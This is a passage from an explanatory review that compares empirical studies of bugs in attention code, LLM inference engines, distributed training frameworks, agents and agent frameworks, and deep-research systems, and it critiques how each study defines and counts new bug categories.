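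| Variant selection | 2.1% | The program chooses or configures the wrong form of attention | A default setting turned off a special form of attention in the model DeBERTa |

The missing division shows how hard such a fault can be to notice. Suppose the keys have length 64, so the divisor is 8, and two tokens have raw scores of 8 and 16. With the division, the scores become 1 and 2, and softmax gives the tokens weights of 27% and 73%. Without it, the weights are 0.03% and 99.97%, so the first token has almost no effect. The program still runs, and Jahan and colleagues say the mistake can look like overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples.

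Most attention faults were easier to notice, since 63.8% caused an immediate error. Another 21.9% gave wrong results that only an inspection would reveal, and 14.2% appeared only after long operation or in rare conditions.

Jahan and colleagues also say that the proportion of kernel faults rose from 18% in 2021 to 42% in 2024. Kernel faults make up only 18.5% of the attention faults over all four years, so the figures probably mean that 18% of the kernel faults came from 2021 and 42% from 2024. If so, the rise may only reflect a growing number of posts.

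### The check against older networks

To show that their categories were new, the researchers sampled 384 faults from older kinds of network. The sample included 230 faults from convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition; 115 from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time; and 39 from hybrids. Two researchers tried to place each fault in the seven categories, but no fault fitted any of them.

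This result was almost guaranteed, because a convolutional network without attention has no queries, attention mask or KV cache that could be faulty. The check suggests that the two researchers applied the categories strictly, but it would have given the same result even if every attention fault were a known type of mistake occurring in an attention component.

Older schemes already cover many of these faults. Queries and keys of different lengths are a case of mismatched tensor shapes, which the 2018 TensorFlow study counted, and a kernel that doesn't suit the hardware is a compatibility problem. Even the main example from Jahan and colleagues fits the older schemes. In a version of the language model BERT, the program processed a text, stored its keys and values, and then processed a longer version of the text. It did not update the relative positions of the new tokens, so the attention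 weights were wrong, but no error appeared. Jahan and colleagues place this fault under Model in the 2020 taxonomy and under logic errors in the scheme of Islam and colleagues. They call the "logic errors" label accurate but too coarse to guide debugging.

The claim that no existing taxonomy could characterise 52% of the faults must therefore mean that the old labels were too general. That is a fair complaint, because a developer can learn much more about where to look from "positional encoding" than from "Model". But the new categories overlap too, and the BERT fault could go under either positional encoding or the KV cache. It would be more informative to give the same attention faults to two groups of developers, one using the old categories and one the new, and compare how quickly they found the causes.

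The study also offers four diagnostic rules. One is that queries and keys of different lengths point to a fault in the projections. According to the text, the rules explain 33.0% of attention faults, but the counts in the table add up to 87 of 292, or 29.8%. The rules were 87% to 93% accurate, but the researchers tested them on the same faults they had derived them from, so accuracy will probably be lower on new faults.

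### Bugs in inference engines

Inference engines such as vLLM have to divide memory and processor time among the users whose requests they answer. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* covers 929 bugs in five such engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The researchers sorted them by symptom and by the phase in which the symptom appeared. A few bugs had two symptoms, so the total is 932:

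| Symptom | Setting up the engine | Converting the model | Serving answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 132 | 108 | 363 | 603 |
| Unexpected output | 1 | 0 | 121 | 122 |
| A feature fails | 0 | 14 | 93 | 107 |
| Abnormal performance | 0 | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 3 | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| Silent error | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 136 | 132 | 664 | 932 |

"Silent error" here covers only hidden faults, such as an engine converting a broken model file without a warning. Most bugs that other studies would call silent are classified under "unexpected output".

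The causes form five groups with 28 leaf categories. Faults in the engine's own functions account for 41% of the 1,053 cause labels, the environment for 29%, configuration for 23%, and input/output and resource management for 4% each. The largest leaf categories are incorrectly implemented algorithms (184), incompatibility with a particular kind of hardware or its software interface (138) and misconfiguration (105). All three have close counterparts in the older framework studies. The clearest additions are faults in converting between text and tokens. The engine split a prompt into the wrong tokens in 12 cases, as when llama.cpp mishandled the word "china", and turned tokens back into text incorrectly in three.

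Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes a wrong answer hard to recognise. The researchers therefore examined what had made people suspicious in 102 bugs that produced unexpected text. The signs were garbled characters (37 bugs), meaningless sentences (20), answers that differed between runs or machines with all randomness turned off (17), unusual length (15) and repetition (13). Some of these signs are weaker evidence of an engine bug than others, because a poor model can also ramble or repeat itself. But when randomness is off and an engine's answer differs from that of the original model, the original answer serves as a reference, and the fault is probably in the engine.

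The sample may include reports that do not describe bugs. The researchers mention a significant number of false positives among the reports labelled as bugs, but they removed only 29 (3%) of the 958 they sampled. Du and colleagues found that fewer than half of TensorFlow's bug-labelled reports described an actual bug. Engine developers may label their reports more carefully, but such a large difference suggests that the researchers' filter was also more lenient.

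### Two studies of the same distributed software

The largest models are trained on many processors because they don't fit in the memory of one, and training them on one would take too long. In data parallelism, each processor holds a copy of the model, trains it on different examples, and exchanges gradients with the others. In model parallelism, each processor holds only part of the model. Pipeline parallelism is a form of this in which the parts work one after another, like stations on an assembly line. All these methods require the processors to communicate constantly. If one processor has fewer batches of examples than the others, the rest may wait indefinitely for its next message.

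Two studies from 2025 examined bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for distributed deep learning. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, June 2025) analysed 308 reports that developers had resolved by changing the framework's code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, December 2025) excluded reports with a linked code change and kept 849 problems that people had met while using the frameworks. The June study therefore mostly describes mistakes by the frameworks' developers, while the December study mostly describes difficulties of their users.

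In the June study, the three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures. Poor performance, errors in the release process and hangs were rarer. The leading causes were API misuse, configuration errors, incorrect implementation and missing checks of preconditions, all of which earlier studies would have recognised. Yu and colleagues attribute four further causes to the distributed nature of the software:

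- **Allocation strategy errors.** DeepSpeed normally created new tensors on the right graphics card, but its developers had overlooked two functions, which put them in the main processor's memory.
- **Communication errors.** A machine in a Colossal-AI cluster failed without telling the main machine, so the display kept showing that it was running normally.
- **Distributed tensor errors.** With pipeline parallelism, a tensor could arrive with its numbers no longer stored in one continuous block, and a PyTorch function that required a continuous block crashed.
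- **Concurrency errors.** One process cleared a store of gradients while others were still using it.

The communication error occurs only with several machines. The tensor error is less specific to distributed systems, because the same PyTorch function also fails on non-continuous tensors on a single machine. Distribution exposed the mistake in this case, and the developers fixed it by substituting a more flexible function.

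The December study sorts problems by stage. The last column shows the share that occurs only in distributed software. The figure for the first stage is what remains after subtracting the others from the published total:

| Stage | Issues | Share | Only in distributed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and importing the software | 210 | 24.7% | about 2% |
| Setting up communication | 79 | 9.3% | 94.9% |
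| Preparing data and model | 51 | 6.0% | 39.2% |
| Training and evaluation | 423 | 49.8% | 58.2% |
| Inference | 86 | 10.1% | 44.2% |
| Total | 849 | 100% | 45.1% |

Ma and colleagues built the first version of their scheme from a random half of these issues. They then labelled the other half in five rounds. When an issue fitted no category, the labeller marked it "Undecided" and proposed a new label. After each round, the team decided which proposed labels to add as categories and reclassified the undecided issues. They added 16 categories of symptom, 18 of root cause and 12 of fix, none of them in the last round.

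These are large additions to a scheme already based on more than 400 issues. The final version has 34 symptoms and 28 causes, so if all the additions were kept, nearly half of the symptoms and almost two-thirds of the causes came from the second half of the data. But it has only six kinds of fix, fewer than the 12 that were added, so the team must have merged some categories or counted finer ones than it published. The last round covered about 85 issues, too few to rule out further rare categories. In the study of inference engines, the second half of the bugs required no new categories, but that study's six symptom categories are much broader.

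Organising causes by stage also creates repetition. Mismatched software or hardware appears in every stage under a slightly different name, from "mismatched version/compatibility" during installation to "mismatched dependency/hardware" during inference. The five categories together contain about 200 issues, or 24% of the total. A reader looking only at the 28 separate causes could easily miss how common this problem is.

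### Bugs in agents

An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and uses the results to choose the next step. Developers often build agents with a framework such as LangChain or AutoGen, which supplies the code around the model.

*When Agents Fail* deals with agents that developers had built, and leaves out repositories belonging to the frameworks' own developers. It covers 1,268 posts and code snippets, of which 951 came from Stack Overflow and the rest from GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Its 11 bug types are:

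| Type | Meaning | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | A step is missing, wrong or unsuitable | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| API | Library conflicts, wrong versions or faults in a library | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration | Wrong settings in the program or its environment | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Argument | A call passes arguments the function doesn't accept | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Prompting | Instructions to the model are wrong or incomplete | 6.3% | 5.6% |
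| Model | The chosen model can't do the task | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Reference | The program imports a wrong or outdated module | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Parsing | The program can't read the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Resource limitation | The user lacks memory, computing power or credits | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Initialisation | A variable or function lacks a proper starting value | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Availability | A model or online service is not available | 1.8% | 0.9% |

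The researchers present parsing, reference, availability, model and resource limitation bugs as unique to agents, but not all of these are. The older framework studies already had categories for missing or wrong imports, and the Microsoft study had one for graphics cards that ran out of memory. Only prompting, model and parsing bugs depend on a language model. Together they make up 15.8% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 8.4% on GitHub, while logic, API and configuration bugs account for about 60% on each site.

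The root causes are also familiar. On Stack Overflow, the two most common are incorrect control flow (14.4% of bugs) and violated package requirements (14.1%). On GitHub, incorrect control flow causes 34.4% of bugs. Data format problems cause only 2.2% of the Stack Overflow bugs. The researchers explain that agents use models somebody else has trained, so their developers rarely prepare training data.

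Crashes are the most common effect, with 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Incorrect output is second, with 16.6% and 14.9%. Some of the 14 effects are specific to agents, such as ignoring a tool or forgetting the earlier conversation. The scheme also records the component where the bug began, and 57.1% of the Stack Overflow bugs began in the agent's core rather than in its planning, memory or tools. Some effects seem to be linked to a particular component: 66.7% of endless loops began in planning, and 53.3% of cases of forgetting began in memory. But these effects are rare, and the percentages probably represent 6 of 9 loops and 8 of 15 cases of forgetting, so they are weak evidence at best.

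### Frameworks for agents and what triggers their bugs

A bug in a framework can affect every agent built with it. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 bugs that developers had fixed in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. Ordinary programming mistakes caused 212 of them (52%), documentation 51 (12%), dependencies and the environment 47 (11%) and misuse by users 11 (3%). The remaining 88 (22%) had causes specific to agents:

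- **Model-related faults (48).** The framework sends a request that a particular model can't handle, or can't interpret the reply. AutoGen, for example, sent several system messages to a Gemini model, which responded only to the last.
- **Mismanaged context (24).** The model receives wrong or incomplete information about its task, its tools or the conversation so far.
- **Orchestration faults (16).** The framework runs the steps in the wrong order or stops at the wrong time.

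Zhang and colleagues also describe three new symptoms, which together account for 11% of the bugs. Agents act in an unexpected order, the framework keeps an incomplete record of what happened (such as a log that omits the tools available to the model), or the framework ignores a user's setting. For example, a LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but all the work ran on the CPU. This last symptom is new only in studies of agents, since Tambon and colleagues had already found a bug that made Keras ignore the user's learning rate.

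The study's main addition is a separate description of what triggers each bug. For 273 bugs with enough information to reproduce them, the researchers recorded the configuration, the input and any special operation involved. A configuration was part of the trigger in 92% of cases, an input pattern in 21% and an operation, such as calling a tool, in 37%. In 8% of the cases involving a configuration, including the Gemini bug, the bug depended on a particular combination of model and client (the code that connects the framework to the model).

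Testers can use this kind of information to decide which combinations to try, which they can't do from a root cause alone. The 92% figure is less informative than the specific combinations, because every agent has to be configured before it can run and the study has no comparison with configurations that worked.

To find out whether triggers carry over between frameworks, the researchers looked for equivalents of 35 bugs in other frameworks. They found at least one for 16 of the bugs (46%). This percentage is not an estimate for agent bugs in general, because they had partly chosen bugs that involved features common to several frameworks, and about half of the equivalents were "variants" that shared only a general pattern.

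Zhang and colleagues also warn that developers neglect to test the layer that communicates with models. This layer had the most bugs (25%), and 47% of its fixes included a test, compared with 66% for the layer that coordinates agents. But 47% is close to the 51% average for all fixes outside the documentation. By this measure, developers neglect the layer that runs and monitors the agents more, since only 31% of its fixes included a test.

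### Labelling bugs automatically

Reading bug reports takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues spent six person-months on their 409 bugs. The researchers behind *When Agents Fail* therefore built a language-model agent, BugReAct, that labels bugs for about one US cent each. It works in two stages:

1. The agent reads a post or code snippet, searches software documentation and forums, and writes an explanation of the bug.
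2. A language model receives the explanation, the original post and the definitions of all the labels, and chooses one label for each aspect.

The researchers tried three models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 64.08% for bug type, root cause and effect on the Stack Overflow and GitHub data. Without the search tools, its score fell to 25.71%. On Hugging Face posts, its labels matched the human ones in 39.4% of cases when it was given only the original post, and in 59.3% when it was also given the replies that contained the solution. Effects were easier for it to label than root causes, as they usually are for people. Newer models may do considerably better.

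Errors at this rate would distort counts of rare categories. Suppose 1,000 bugs belong to 11 types and one type has 20 of them. If the tool is right 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it will label 12 of the 20 correctly and wrongly add about 39 bugs from other types, for a total of about 51. Prompting, model and parsing bugs are all fairly rare, so an automatic count might overstate how common these new-seeming categories are.

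A second person checked the Hugging Face labels and agreed with the first person on 93.33% of bug types and 97.14% of root causes. The reviewer had already seen both the first person's labels and the tool's, so this agreement is weaker support for the human labels than the same agreement between independent labelers would be. For now, a tool like this is better suited to suggesting labels for a person to check against the fix.

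### Defects in runs of deep-research systems

A deep-research system is an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web many times. For *EMBERS*, the researchers collected 1,932 runs of three such systems and examined 384 that had ended in a wrong answer. They did not look for mistakes in the code. They read the record of each run and classified the first error that the system never corrected:

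| Stage | Defect | Share of the 384 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forming subquestions | Misread ambiguous wording | 18.8% |
| | Dropped a necessary detail | 18.5% |
| | Overlooked an important clue | 17.4% |
| | Could not identify something from an indirect description | 10.9% |
| Searching | Could not read a relevant web page | 11.2% |
| | Used poorly worded searches | 5.7% |
| | Followed a more popular topic | 4.7% |
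| | Mistranslated a name or phrase | 2.6% |
| Final reasoning | Had the facts but failed at a simple operation | 10.2% |

In one run, a system looking for the period in which a film is set left the word "setting" out of its search, so the search could return the release date instead. In another, the system was asked to add the years of John Lennon's birth and death (1940 + 1980 = 3,920), but it added the separate digits.

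The first stage accounts for 65.6% of the errors, partly because of the counting rule. If a system misreads the question and later makes a mistake in arithmetic, only the misreading counts. The researchers did not correct the first error and rerun the system, so they don't know how often correcting it would have led to the right answer. Several categories also describe the question as much as the system. An "obscure description", for example, is closer to what Zhang and colleagues would record as a trigger than to a root cause.

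### Old categories under new names

Three old kinds of mistake recur throughout these studies, although the definitions vary. The percentages for inference engines are shares of cause labels. The percentages for distributed software combine the December study's stage-specific categories. The percentages for agents cover the Stack Overflow bugs, and the configuration figure gives the share of a bug type, not of a cause.

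| Kind of mistake | Inference engines | Distributed software | Agents | Agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse | 7% | no separate count | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Incompatible or missing software or hardware | 29% | about 24% | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Misconfiguration | 10% | about 25% | 18.1% | no separate category |

Many of the new categories name the faulty part of the system, which helps in finding a bug but doesn't identify a new kind of mistake. Ordinary software can also have outdated caches, for example, so an outdated KV cache isn't a new kind of bug. The stronger cases for novelty involve the exchange between a program and a language model. A prompt is ordinary text, so no compiler checks it, and a model may return an answer in a form the program didn't expect, even if its previous answer had the right form.

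A SmolAgents bug shows what a new category can add. A manager agent was supposed to pass tasks to other agents by calling them with an argument named "task". The framework's built-in prompt told the model that the only argument it could use was "request". The model could not delegate its tasks until the developers corrected the wording. The labels below follow from each scheme's definitions, except for "prompt fault", which Zhang and colleagues assigned themselves:

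| Scheme | Label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues, 2020 | None; the nearest leaf is "wrong API usage" | The scheme excludes bugs inside frameworks |
| Islam and colleagues, 2019 | API misuse or wrong documentation | The "developer" who followed the false description was a language model |
| *When Agents Fail* | API bug for someone using the framework, prompting bug for someone who wrote the prompt | The type depends on who owns the prompt |
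| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mismanaged context, subtype "prompt fault" | The name of the larger category is vague |

With the label "prompt fault", a developer would know to check the file containing the mistake, which only the model reads. The 2019 category "wrong documentation" comes surprisingly close, since the prompt was in effect a faulty manual for the model, but a developer would take it to mean documentation written for people. If the label also included the trigger, an agent managing other agents, a tester would know how to reproduce the problem.

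### When an unwanted output counts as a bug

The SmolAgents prompt was clearly a mistake because it contradicted the code, but often there is no such contradiction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish bugs in a framework, bugs in an application built with it, and task-level failures, in which the agent misses its goal although the code works as intended. They exclude task-level failures from their study, but most of the defects in *EMBERS* are of this kind.

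It is practical to keep failures separate from bugs because the same code can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The research system WebSailor answered 18.34% of the questions in one test correctly on a single attempt, but only 6% correctly on all three of three attempts. If every wrong answer were a separate bug, the number of bugs would depend on how often somebody ran the program. But if each question had the same 18.34% chance every time, only about 0.6% would be answered correctly three times in a row. The system therefore handles some questions much more reliably than others, so its failures are not purely random and can be investigated.

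A bug also need not be a mistake in the code. The 2020 taxonomy already includes unsuitable training data, and the prompt, the weights and the choice of model are parts of the system that somebody can change too.

As with the bank's cheque reader, the answer depends on what the system was required to do. Sometimes the standard is exact. An inference engine should reproduce the behaviour of the model it runs, so a difference larger than rounding can explain indicates a bug even before anyone has found the cause. In other cases the requirement is a rate, such as a research assistant answering 90% of a set of questions correctly. One wrong answer doesn't violate it, but a rate of 70% does, and the cause may lie in the model, the prompt or the search tool. Without a stated requirement, the answer depends mostly on what users had reason to expect.

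By this standard, the failed sum of two years could be a bug or an acceptable error. If the system had to do arithmetic reliably, its developers made a design mistake by not giving the model a calculator or checking its results. If they had promised only a certain overall accuracy, the run failed but the system may still meet its requirement. The category for unreadable web pages also mixes bugs with other failures. A browsing tool that loads a page but drops the paragraph with the answer has an ordinary bug that a programmer can reproduce and fix. When a website blocks automated visitors, the tool may be working as its developers intended.
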